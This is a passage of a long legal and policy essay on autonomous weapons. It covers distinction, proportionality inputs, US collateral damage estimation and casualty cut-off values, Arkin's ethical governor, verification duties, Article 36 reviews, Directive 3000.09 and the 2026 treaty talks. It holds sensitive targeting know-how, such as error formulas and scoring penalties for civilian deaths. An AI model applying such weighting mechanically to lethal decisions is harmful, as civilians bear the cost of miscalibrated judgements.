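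The Red Cross would rule out any use of autonomous weapons to target people. In the position Trabucco and Heller quote, it argues that protecting civilians and people who are *hors de combat* requires humans to make "difficult and highly contextual" assessments of conduct, intent and causation in each attack. This argument is broader than the one from identical images, which doesn't apply to an enemy soldier in uniform firing a machine gun. Its advantage is that nobody has to decide in advance which battlefields are simple enough for autonomous weapons, when even that soldier may drop the gun and raise his hands while the drone is on its way.

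### Attacking only military objects

Software would also not have to judge whether a person may be attacked if it could select only objects. The legal scholar Marco Sassòli proposes limiting autonomous targeting to categories that are "without question" targetable. Strictly applied, that would leave mainly equipment that is military by nature, such as tanks. Trabucco and Heller call this a straightforward fix that would "essentially guarantee" compliance with distinction.

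Their example of a parked truck shows what the fix achieves. An attacker has to recognise that the object is a vehicle, that it is a truck rather than a tank, that it is a civilian truck, and that it is carrying building supplies rather than ammunition. All but the last of these concern the object's appearance or type. A drone that attacks only tanks can ignore the truck without knowing what is inside, so the irreducible error about the truck's use no longer matters.

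But "guarantee" is too strong even with a tank. A detector can mistake a combine harvester for one, as earlier sections explained. Even when the detection is correct, children may be playing on a tank that its crew has left, or medics may be pulling a wounded driver out of the hatch. Their presence affects the harm the attacker must expect, though it doesn't change the nature of the tank. The crew may also be climbing out to surrender. Wood regards surrendering crews and nearby wounded as further challenges, but not insurmountable ones.

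A vehicle's shape doesn't show who owns it. If an army captures a T-72 and drives it back to its own lines, one of its own drones programmed to target T-72s may attack it. That would be friendly fire, not a breach of the rule protecting civilians. But ownership also matters for civilians if a farmer has towed the tank home or a salvage firm is cutting it up.

An abandoned tank may still be a lawful target if the enemy could recover and repair it. A burnt-out hull probably isn't, because attacking it wouldn't offer the definite military advantage that Article 52(2) requires. Many towns in eastern Europe display an old tank as a war memorial. A detector may correctly identify the memorial as a tank, but it contributes nothing to military action. Developers could exclude known memorials by their coordinates, and heat or movement might help to separate working vehicles from wrecks, though a parked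 tank with a cold engine would remain ambiguous.

These cases are much rarer than armed civilians in a civil war, and most of them require checks that engineers can at least test. Limiting the software to distinctive military equipment is therefore much better than letting it select people. This limit works best away from towns, where civilians are unlikely to be on or beside a tank.

The restriction may be hard to keep. Wood notes that both Russia and Ukraine, short of equipment, have used civilian vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and transport assault troops. A drone that attacks only tanks will ignore them, and an army that is losing ground to soldiers in vans will want to add vans to its list of targets. The software would then have to distinguish a van carrying troops from one carrying wounded soldiers or a family, which may look the same with the doors closed.

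## What would software need in order to judge proportionality?

A drone that attacks only tanks may still find one next to an occupied house. The law doesn't forbid every attack that will probably kill civilians, so someone has to estimate the harm, estimate the military advantage and decide whether the harm would be excessive. Software can help a lot with estimating harm, mostly by using information people collect before launch. A drone's sensors can't measure how much destroying the tank would help the attacker's operation, or how many civilian deaths would be excessive.

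### Five inputs

Gillard (2018), writing for the British think tank Chatham House, divides the proportionality judgement into steps. The attacker asks whether the attack would cause a particular harm and whether that harm is reasonably foreseeable, gives the harm a weight, and balances it against the weight of the expected advantage. A drone would need roughly five inputs to carry out these steps.

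| Input | What the drone might sense | What people can load before launch | What may stay out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and objects near the target | Visible people, vehicles and buildings | Maps, lists of protected sites, population estimates | People indoors, or who arrived after the estimate |
| The weapon's effects there | Rough distances between the target and its surroundings | Hazard distances for the warhead and fuse | Fuel or explosives inside a building |
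| The probability of each harm | Movement of people, errors in the drone's own position | Test results for the warhead and guidance | How well a particular wall will protect someone |
| The military advantage | Whether the target is still there | A value set by the commander | Changes in the operation after the radio link fails |
| The standard of excessiveness | Nothing | A limit set by the commander | A judgement about a case nobody foresaw |

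Counting people near the target covers only part of the harm. Gillard also includes disease and damage to the natural environment, and sees no reason in principle to exclude mental harm, although it is hard to measure. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, ask how an attacker should compare damage to one electrical substation with damage to several empty warehouses. A detector that labels them all "building" does not help the attacker make that comparison.

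Lawyers also disagree about which harms count. Schmitt and Schauss include foreseeable indirect harm, such as people freezing to death after an attack cuts off their electricity in winter. They note that the US Law of War Manual counts only immediate or direct harm. A developer would have to choose between these positions before writing the software.

Military advantage is even harder for a drone to assess, because it depends on the circumstances as well as the vehicle. Schmitt and Schauss measure it by the attack's effect on the fighting. Disrupting the enemy's communications achieves less if there is a backup system, and attacking troops who are retreating in disarray usually achieves less than attacking troops who are still fighting. A radar vehicle could go from vital to nearly worthless within a day without looking any different from the air.

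### How armed forces estimate collateral damage

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes how the US military estimated civilian harm at the time. A classified version has since replaced it, so some details may have changed. The basic tool is a hazard radius, which covers both the weapon's effects and the likely error in where it lands. That error combines two others:

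total error = √(guidance error² + target location error²)

Each error is the distance within which 90% of cases fall. If the guidance error is 3 metres and the location error is 4 metres, the total error is 5 metres.

An analyst draws the hazard area around the target and looks for civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst goes through up to five levels of increasing detail. In the early levels, the analyst starts with a radius that covers almost any US conventional weapon and then replaces it with one for a specific weapon. At the fourth level, the analyst considers restrictions such as a delayed fuse, which makes the warhead explode underground or inside the target. If civilian objects are still at risk, the analyst estimates casualties at the fifth level.

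People can still be hurt when the estimate is "low". At the first three levels, the military sets the radius so that an unprotected person standing outside it has less than a 10% chance of serious wounds. If ten people stood just outside, each with an independent 9% chance, there would be a 61% chance that at least one suffered serious wounds. The real risk would probably be lower, because the military rounds its radii up.

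Software already does much of the calculation behind a proportionality judgment. *Warriors and War Algorithms* (Thorne, 2020), a US Air Force officer's paper for the Naval War College, describes software that simulates a strike hundreds or thousands of times, using different realistic values for the uncertain quantities in each run. The combined results give the probable damage. Another program compares the weapon's effects with nearby buildings and population estimates to predict casualties.

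The population estimates are much cruder than the weapon models. Thorne says a common source is a global data set with a resolution of one kilometre, updated once a year. If one of its squares contained 2,000 people, spread evenly, there would be an average of 1.4 people within 15 metres of any aim point, whether it was an apartment block or an empty field. Analysts can use separate densities for day and night, but Thorne notes that the data reflect peacetime habits and become less accurate in a war, when people may flee or crowd into shelters.

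The US method also leaves out weapon malfunctions, secondary explosions and passers-by whose presence nobody can predict. A drone's camera could help with passers-by, since it may see a cyclist who wasn't there when the analyst finished. Secondary explosions are harder to predict from the air. Thorne cites a 2015 strike on a car bomb factory in Iraq, where explosives stored inside blew up and reportedly caused 70 civilian casualties.

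When time is short, observers on the ground or aircrew may make a quicker estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a "degraded mode" that can increase risk, and want a certified analyst in the approval chain. An estimate made on board a drone would have similar limits, and no analyst would be involved.

### From estimate to legal judgement

The Joint Chiefs of Staff reduce the method to five questions:

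1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or other hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would a different weapon or method of attack reduce the harm and still achieve the mission?
4. If not, how many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure?
5. Would the harm be excessive relative to the expected advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

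The method uses radii and tables to estimate harm, but it doesn't determine whether that harm would be excessive. Risking one life to destroy a broken-down supply truck may be disproportionate, while risking several to stop a major assault may be lawful. The Joint Chiefs warn that the estimates are not "ground truth" and that commanders must consider other factors. French joint doctrine from CICDE (2014) describes such estimates as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework".

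For years the US military also used a limit on civilian casualties, called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If the estimate exceeded it, the commander needed a superior's approval. Defense Daily, a US trade publication, traces the idea to the first night of the Afghan war in 2001, when an armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. A military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around him weren't civilians. Peter Gersten, who headed the drone operations cell, said they were bodyguards.

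The limit on expected civilian casualties was 30 in Iraq in 2003, but zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. It also varied by target, and Gersten gives examples of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* cites a report that Israel raised its limit from one civilian to 15 for each high-level Hamas operative. These limits are policy choices and can be stricter or looser than the law. A drone could easily compare a casualty estimate with a limit, but meeting the limit wouldn't show that the attack was proportionate.

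The same problem affects tests of language models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses the casualty value from US practice to set thresholds for acceptable civilian harm in a benchmark of military decisions. A clear threshold makes models easier to compare, but staying below it is better evidence that a model can follow a policy than that it could judge proportionality when the value of the target changes.

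The Pentagon dropped the limits in 2018, saying they were neither effective nor useful. Gersten's account partly supports this view, because he says his superior approved his requests to exceed the limit "100 times out of 100". Chris Woods of Airwars told Defense Daily that lower limits led to less civilian harm and made commanders think about the people on the ground. The Pentagon and Woods could both be right, since a limit that superiors routinely waive may still make someone stop and ask. Software that treated the limit as a permission would lose that benefit.

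It's also unclear how accurate the casualty estimates are. Marc Garlasco, a former US targeting official, told Defense Daily that the military never checks expected deaths against actual ones. The Pentagon replied that it routinely updates its method, but that measuring the effect of a single software tool isn't practical. Larry Lewis, who has studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, disagreed and said that predicted and actual harm differ. Defense Daily notes that an overestimate can needlessly restrict an armed force, while an underestimate endangers civilians, so correcting these errors could help both. Software trained on past estimates would learn to reproduce those predictions, including their errors.

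### A truck, a minibus and a bystander

Suppose a drone's software judges that a vehicle is 80% likely to be a military truck and 20% likely to be a minibus carrying three civilians, all of whom would die in the attack. A civilian standing nearby has a 50% chance of death in either case. If the attacker trusts the identification as a truck, only the bystander counts:

expected civilian deaths = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

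If the attacker also counts the chance that the vehicle is a minibus, the figure more than doubles:

expected civilian deaths = 0.5 + (0.2 × 3) = 1.1

There is a 40% chance that no civilian dies, a 40% chance that one does, a 10% chance that three do and a 10% chance that all four do, so neither figure describes a single likely outcome. The 80% must also be a reliable probability for that place, and a detector's confidence score usually isn't.

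Lawyers dispute whether the 0.6 deaths from a possible mistake belong in the proportionality sum. Schmitt and Schauss put them under a different question, whether the attacker may treat the vehicle as a military objective at all. For proportionality, they compare:

Σ (value of each civilian or object × probability of harm)

with

value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it

Doubt about the target still affects this comparison, because attacking the wrong vehicle won't achieve the desired effect. If there is an 80% chance that the vehicle is a truck, the expected advantage falls by a fifth. Schmitt and Schauss stress that their formulas are aids to thinking and that nobody should apply them mechanically.

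Misidentification should stay out of the sum mainly because a valuable target could otherwise outweigh serious doubt. Suppose the vehicle is 20% likely to be a missile launcher and 80% likely to be the minibus. Expected civilian deaths are then 0.5 + (0.8 × 3) = 2.9. If a commander would accept three deaths to destroy a launcher, a simple formula might permit the attack even though the vehicle is probably a minibus. The duties to distinguish and verify should rule out that attack before anyone weighs its advantage. Separating the questions doesn't fully remove the danger, because Schmitt and Schauss also allow more doubt when the target is more valuable.

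The argument for counting misidentification is that the passengers would die all the same. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, but their method starts from a confirmed identification, so its casualty estimate leaves out what may be the largest risk. In the example, a commander who saw only the figure of 0.5 would be unaware of more than half of the expected deaths.

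The safest approach is probably to keep the legal tests separate but show the commander both figures. The software would first have to meet a standard of certainty about the target that no military advantage could lower. The commander would then weigh the harm to the bystander, knowing that the total number of expected civilian deaths is 1.1.

Even the bystander could count as 0.5, 1 or 0 deaths, depending on the legal view taken. Schmitt and Schauss would count a 50% chance of death as half a death. They report that most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide to the law on cyber operations, rejected this kind of discounting. Under the majority's view, the attacker either reasonably expects the death and counts it in full, or regards it as speculative and ignores it. Experts who wrote a Harvard manual on air and missile warfare counted harm that was "more likely than not",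 which would exclude a chance of exactly 50%.

The choice matters more in a crowd. If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of death, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them dies. Software that applied a "more likely than not" test to each person separately would count no deaths, while software that multiplied each harm by its probability would count one. The second method seems the better starting point, but a government would have to adopt that reading of the law.

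### People the camera can't see

The calculation assumes that the drone has found everyone nearby. Roofs, trees and vehicles hide people, so a visual count, false detections aside, is normally a lower bound on the number present. If the truck is beside a house with four people inside, each with a 10% chance of death, expected deaths rise from 0.5 to 0.9 without any change in the image. Software that treated "no people detected" as "no people present" would leave those four people out of the calculation.

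An American strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 shows how large this error can be. According to Defense Daily, the target was two snipers on the second floor of a building. The bomb killed them and set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The investigating officer found that the commander hadn't known about the civilians and would have refused the strike if he had.

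Other kinds of data can reveal some hidden people. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes Palantir software that searches for schools, hospitals, housing and similar sites within a user-set distance of a target. Users also choose the data sources, though the software always includes the US list of protected sites. Since that list can be out of date, Palantir sees potential in adding phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid groups. A planner could run this check before launch and load the results into a drone, but without a radio link the drone couldn't receive an update if a family later moved into an empty house.

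### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed the best-known design for building such judgements into a weapon. His "ethical governor", developed in the late 2000s, is software that sits between the system that plans an attack and the weapon. It checks each planned use of force against rules that people have encoded from the law of war and the rules of engagement. It permits an attack only if the mission requires it and no rule forbids it, and searches for the weapon and method of attack that would keep civilian harm within acceptable limits and as low as possible.

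The governor would enforce a fixed rule against firing near a hospital every time, however urgent the mission. Engineers could also inspect the rules and record why the governor blocked an attack, which is much harder with a single neural network. But the governor can apply its rules only to the facts it receives, so if the detector labels a minibus as a truck, the governor will assess the attack as if the target were a truck. Someone must also specify how much civilian harm each level of military advantage can justify.

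Recent simulations still have that dependence. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025), a simulated weapon weighs the protection of friendly forces against proportionality. The scenario assumes that the weapon's systems already provide reliable scores for both. The method may be useful for combining scores, but it doesn't address how to produce reliable ones, which is the most difficult part of the problem.

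*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates how a team of humans and AI weighs military advantage against collateral damage over time. The team could achieve a lawful balance at first, but when uncertainty about the surroundings was high, the military advantage later fell below zero while the risk of collateral damage stayed high. This happened partly because the model tied advantage to how much authority the AI was given, so the simulation is weak evidence of how often real attacks would become disproportionate. It does illustrate why a favourable score at launch may not last.

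### Limits set before launch

A commander can instead make most of the judgement in advance and give the drone limits that keep it within the circumstances the commander considered. These might cover the area, the time, the types of target, the number of attacks and the minimum distance from buildings. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes a description of Israel's Harpy NG as a possible model. This loitering munition searches for enemy radars in an area that people have chosen, can stay in the air for up to nine hours and has set limits on its range.

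The US estimation method includes a technique that would suit such limits. For a moving target, an analyst can draw a circle with the weapon's hazard radius around each civilian object along the target's likely route, and any strike inside a circle would count as high risk. A planner could load these circles into a drone as no-attack zones. If a warhead's hazard radius were 30 metres, the drone would have to wait until the truck was more than 30 metres from every known house, plus a margin for position errors.

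This is easier to test than a general ability to judge proportionality, because engineers can check whether the drone stays out of the circles. It also allows better use of the simulations Thorne describes. He suggests combining them into one system that compares many options for the same target and ranks them by chance of success and expected civilian casualties, instead of accepting the first option that is good enough. Planners could run this comparison before launch, with more computing power and time than a drone has.

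Limits only work if the commander foresees what matters. No-attack zones around houses don't protect a bus that stops next to the truck on an open road. Jamming may also disrupt the drone's navigation, and it could then enter a zone without detecting the mistake. Long missions are riskier because the situation has more time to change. The ALMA demonstration described earlier lasted less than 320 seconds, so a commander's assessment of the area could still be recent for most of the flight. That would be much harder to achieve in a nine-hour search.

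### Aborting when the drone detects a person

A stricter rule would make the drone abandon an attack whenever it detected any person near the target. The software wouldn't need to decide whether that person was a civilian or how many civilian deaths the target would justify. Most of its mistaken detections would also make it hold back, so if it took a scarecrow for a person, it would abandon an attack it could have carried out.

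The rule still relies on seeing people in time. With the narrow camera described earlier, a person is only about six pixels wide when the drone is five seconds from impact. If a detector misses 15% of visible people and its misses are independent, it will miss all three people in a group about 0.3% of the time. But it will always miss people under a roof, however many there are. The rule therefore works best in open country and needs no-attack zones around buildings.

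It would also prevent many lawful attacks. Soldiers are people, so a drone would turn away from a tank with a crew member in the hatch. An enemy could protect its vehicles by standing soldiers or mannequins beside them. David Deptula, a retired US general, similarly argues in Defense Daily that the zero-casualty limit was much stricter than the law and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

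Deptula's objection is persuasive for a war in which delay gets people killed, but less so for a cheap drone that can wait or look for another target. A commander who thinks an attack is worth the risk to civilians can still order it with a weapon under human control. The abort rule would leave those attacks to people and allow autonomous attacks only when the drone detects nobody. Its main drawback is military, since the vehicles an army most wants to destroy usually have people in or around them.

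### If advantage changes during the attack

A commander might value a truck highly because it is carrying ammunition to an assault that begins in an hour. If the assault is cancelled while the drone is in flight, the truck looks the same, but destroying it achieves much less. The expected civilian harm could then be excessive even if nobody has moved. A drone that has lost its communications link won't receive the information it needs to cancel the attack.

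Preset values can also become inaccurate when several drones attack at once. Suppose an army wants to stop a convoy by destroying any three of its ten trucks. The first three strikes may have great value, while the fourth adds little. If each drone keeps the value it was given at launch, the fourth may strike despite the same risk to civilians, for almost no gain. Drones that share information could reduce the value after each success, but jamming might block their communication.

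People face these problems too. A pilot may not hear that an assault has been cancelled, and an artillery crew can't recall a shell. The Rendulic Rule, described earlier, allows for such gaps in their knowledge, which is a good reason not to demand perfect information from a machine. But the people who launch a drone know in advance that it may lose contact, so they can give the assigned value an expiry time, after which the drone must stop attacking. A short flight leaves less time for circumstances to change, though an important change can happen in a minute.

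### Comparing lives with military advantage

A harder objection is that a child's life and a destroyed radar can't be measured in a common unit. Schmitt and Schauss recount that some of the diplomats who negotiated Additional Protocol I raised this problem in the 1970s. Software could multiply each expected death by 5 and each radar by 20, but those weights would be a moral choice presented as a calculation. More images, real or synthetic, wouldn't show whether the weights were right.

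Human commanders also have no common unit for comparing civilian harm with military advantage. The legal test is what a reasonable attacker would conclude in the same circumstances, and reasonable people may disagree. The changing US casualty limits suggest that these judgments depend heavily on policy and on who is deciding. There may be no single correct answer, so critics can't reject software merely for failing to produce one.

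Jensen goes further and argues that the treaty's rules on precautions require a particular analysis but do not require a human to do it, and that machines may one day do it as well as people or better. The ICRC's demand for human judgement, described earlier, also covers proportionality. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) takes a practical position closer to the ICRC's and expects that weighing a threat against the risks of a response will usually involve some human control.

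Jensen is right that a human decision isn't automatically careful, but his argument would be stronger if a machine could get all the information a proportionality analysis requires. A drone with a camera and no radio link can't receive information about why its target matters or how the wider operation has changed. A commander can seek that information, explain the decision and answer for it afterwards. Until a system can get the same information, it seems better for people to weigh civilian lives against military advantage before launch, and for software to enforce the limits they set.

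### What Scaleout's ranking describes

Scaleout's published ranking method shows how different ranking is from judging proportionality. The company's post mentions class, sightings and confidence, but it doesn't mention nearby civilians as a factor in the ranking or in deciding whether to continue the pursuit after the drone loses sight of its target.

The system may still have such a term, since the full formula is unpublished. A customer might also add a penalty for civilians or use separate software to block an attack. But the detector in the post recognises only military vehicles, so any information about civilians would have to come from another detector or from maps loaded before launch.

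Adding a penalty would be simple:

score = target value × confidence − k × expected civilian deaths

In the earlier ranking example, a possible launcher scored 5 and a command vehicle scored 4.5. Suppose an attack on the launcher would cause two expected civilian deaths and an attack on the command vehicle none. If k is 0.1, the launcher's score falls to 4.8 and the drone still attacks it. If k is 1, the score falls to 3 and the drone attacks the command vehicle instead. The value of k is a judgement about how much military value a life should outweigh, and the drone's camera can't supply it.

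Even a large penalty might not prevent a disproportionate attack, because a ranking always puts some target first. If the launcher is the only target in view, it will rank first whatever its score. The software would need a separate rule that allowed it to attack nothing.

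## What proof and limits are required before such a weapon is used?

The law of war sets no maximum error rate for a weapon that selects its own targets. Neither does the treaty duty to review new weapons or the main US directive on autonomous weapons, and neither of those two requires developers to publish their training data. An attacker still needs good grounds to believe that a target is lawful. Once a drone has lost its radio link, those grounds can come only from what people checked before launch and from the drone's own sensors.

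### How certain must an attacker be?

Lawyers usually ask whether a reasonable attacker, with the information reasonably available at the time, would have concluded that the target was lawful. Under this test, a commander who hits a civilian lorry after careful checks may have acted lawfully. Firing at an unidentified shape may break the law even if the shape turns out to be a tank.

Attackers cannot rely on ignorance, because they have a duty to verify their targets. Wolf quotes the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia as saying that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets. A commander who never asked how often a drone's detector mistakes lorries for launchers would have trouble showing that he reasonably believed a target was a launcher.

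The rule on doubt applies to any uncertainty left after those checks. If the slightest doubt barred an attack, hardly any attack would be lawful, so lawyers generally read the rule as covering only doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. Schmitt and Schauss would accept more doubt for a more valuable target.

Wolf comes closest to connecting these rules with a model's score. He calls a cue such as a uniform a "proxy feature" because it only tends to accompany the fact that makes someone a lawful target. The attacker must have reason to think the proxy is reliable enough in that particular conflict.

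Wolf then treats the cut-off as a choice of "sufficient probability". In his example, people who match a profile completely are targets 99% of the time, but only half of all targets match it completely. Accepting a 90% match would find more targets but also put more civilians at risk. He names no correct figure and leaves the commander to quantify and balance the two errors. The commander can't use a detector's confidence score as that probability unless someone has calibrated it for the local traffic.

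### Verification at each stage

Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage of targeting. The table shows how his stages apply to a drone in practice.

| Stage | A possible mistake | Check before launch | Check possible without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding which classes are lawful targets | Treating every truck as military | Legal review of the class list | None |
| Choosing a method | Sending a drone where a human spotter would make fewer mistakes | Comparison of the methods' error rates | None |
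| Choosing features | Relying on shapes that local farm vehicles share | Tests on local civilian vehicles | None |
| Classifying the object | Labelling a harvester as a tank | Tests of the version that will fly | A look from another angle or with a heat camera |
| Locating the target | Resuming pursuit of the wrong vehicle | Tests in which the target disappears from view | Comparison with earlier images |

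A drone can examine an object again, but this won't reveal that its developers gave it the wrong target classes. Wolf mentions that attackers in the Kosovo war bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because they mistook it for a different building.

The law requires only feasible checks. In Wolf's reading, a check is feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage it causes. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and a slower method would halve its mistakes. If two in ten of the proposed targets are civilians, the slower method spares 100 people, but if only one in 100 is a civilian, it spares five. The law might therefore require the delay at the higher error rate but not at the lower one.

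A force that hasn't measured its error rate can't make this comparison, so Wolf puts measuring it first among the possible precautions. An extremely high error rate that human operators don't correct may make the method indiscriminate, and then no military disadvantage can justify using it. Wolf's figures are shares of the proposed targets, so a force would have to re-estimate them wherever the base rate differs.

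Jamming may make human confirmation infeasible for a particular drone, but anyone whose status is in doubt is still presumed to be a civilian. The commander also chose the method of attack, and would need a reason for not using a slower weapon with a human observer if one was available.

### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state reviews its own weapons. The article doesn't prescribe a test or a pass mark, or require the state to publish the result.

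The review would be hard to do properly without a civilian false-alarm rate, because whether a drone can be directed at a specific military objective, as the Protocol requires, depends partly on how often its detector selects something else. A reviewer should also ask which civilian vehicles were in the training images and whether anyone tested the detector on real ones. The words "some or all" allow a conditional answer, such as approval for open country but not for towns.

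Article 36 doesn't specify when a retrained model becomes a new weapon. Adding vans to the target classes seems a clear case for another review. Retraining the model to recognise the same tanks in snow is a less clear case, although it may change the model's errors on civilian vehicles just as much.

It can also be unclear which components count as part of the weapon. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari examines a definition that government experts adopted in September 2026. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and lethally engage a target without an operator's intervention. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which would have excluded a weather station if the missile battery using its data could operate without it.

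Sari argues that the new wording, read literally, could cover any sensor or program that can contribute to an autonomous attack, and might bring it under Article 36. He doubts that governments clearly intended this. A broad review would make sense for drones that share detections, because one drone can target something that another has misidentified.

### What the US directive requires

The United States hasn't joined the Protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate".

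The definitions in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 determine which drones need the strictest review. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select either a single target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank doesn't count as a specific group, so a drone sent to attack any T-72 it finds is an autonomous weapon. Three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Human-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks are exempt from these approvals if they target only objects, not people.

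Before development, the officials must verify that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets" and that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or get input from an operator, though a jammed drone can only break off.

The directive also requires realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, but the directive doesn't say how much confidence is sufficient. It has an under secretary oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so the department may have figures that it doesn't publish. The directive aims for an "acceptable" level of unintended attacks that still allows the weapon to do its job. A programme could apparently meet this wording with an overall accuracy score that doesn't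 show the weapon's errors on civilian vehicles.

The directive requires data sources to be transparent to "relevant personnel", who must be able to audit them, but it gives the public no such right. An official could use this requirement to ask how many training images were synthetic and which civilian vehicles they showed.

The directive's rules on updates are stricter than Article 36's. Senior officials must review a weapon again if changes to its algorithms, targets or intended environment take it substantially outside what they approved. After the initial operational tests, smaller changes need enough testing to show that critical safety features still work. Engineers must also be able to reprogram the weapon quickly, which is valuable when a detector starts misclassifying buses as launchers, although frequent updates create a testing problem.

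The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver's wording doesn't cover the separate sections on testing and legal review, so those duties seem to remain.

### The pending revision and the 2026 targeting doctrine

The Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomy in weapons may no longer be in force. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, a period that ended in September. Secondary accounts conflict on whether the Pentagon has issued the revision.

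The Pentagon had already changed its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the document contrasts current systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". The document also warns against over-reliance on AI, calls for ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them, and keeps commanders responsible for complying with the law of war.

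The Pentagon replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the doctrine if the reply describes present practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. Outsiders can't easily judge, because the latest public edition of the doctrine dates from 2018. Human monitoring also needs a communications link, so it offers no protection once a drone's link has been jammed.

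Demand for reviews is likely to grow. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a planned new command is due to begin initial operations by October 2027, and that its mission includes rapidly building affordable uncrewed systems at scale.

### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover arms such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the treaty's expert group adopted a non-binding set of elements for a possible agreement.

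The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised them at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and specify how people should exercise both. People must also be able to understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances.

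An earlier draft, from August, included a paragraph requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, according to an ICRC (2026) working paper. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text dropped all four requirements, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

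The loss of the reliability and traceability requirements was significant for detectors trained on synthetic images. A reliability requirement would have naturally supported demands for a measured civilian false-alarm rate, and traceability might have meant keeping a record of the training images. The remaining duty to understand a weapon's effects could support similar demands, but less directly.

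States also disagree about what they accepted. *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says Washington sought flexibility on human judgement. In a United Nations transcript, Türkiye says the references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. On that view, a commander who chooses the area and the target classes before launch might already have exercised enough control.

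The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. According to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, seven countries had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. A later compromise proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. The conference settled on two years of work, but Yeni Şafak reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead. According to Anews, the expert group can recommend whether the result should be binding, but that question is still open.

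Support for binding rules is broad. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, lists 98 states in favour midway through the conference, and 163 had voted for a UN resolution on the subject in October. But the convention works by consensus, which gives a few determined opponents great influence. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, names the United States and Russia as opponents.

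### Would a treaty help?

Russia argues in the United Nations transcript that existing law applies in full, that nobody has made a convincing case for further restrictions, and that states should choose their own methods of control. It adds that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States also prefers national guidelines.

Austria replies that separate national interpretations could undermine the law. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the assessments the law requires, and warns that armed groups and criminals could acquire weapons that target people, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Others see a gap in accountability because the law places obligations on states and individuals but not on machines, as in den Bosch told ThePrint.

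Russia is right that an indiscriminate attack is already illegal, whatever software guides the drone. The accountability argument for a treaty is also weaker when people chose the target area and the object class, as they apparently did in Zaporizhzhia. A better argument is that existing law lets each state decide privately how much testing is enough, and nobody outside can check its decision. A treaty could require common tests, including one for the civilian false-alarm rate.

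The ICRC (2026) proposes a simpler rule that would make two limits discussed earlier binding. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict all others to targeting objects that are military by nature. Inspectors could check a captured drone's target classes against the rule, at least when its software is unencrypted. The rule wouldn't bind states that refused to join.

### Limits on use, and their cost under jamming

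A commander can limit how a drone is used without waiting for a treaty. The limits below address different errors, and some reduce the drone's usefulness much more than others when the link fails.

| Limit | Error it mainly reduces | Error that remains | Cost when jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military objects only | Wrong judgements about a person's status or a van's use | Civilian vehicles mistaken for military ones | No added cost, but the drone ignores troops in vans |
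| Bounded area and time | Attacks in untested places or on old intelligence | Mistakes inside the boundary | Less usable area if navigation is uncertain |
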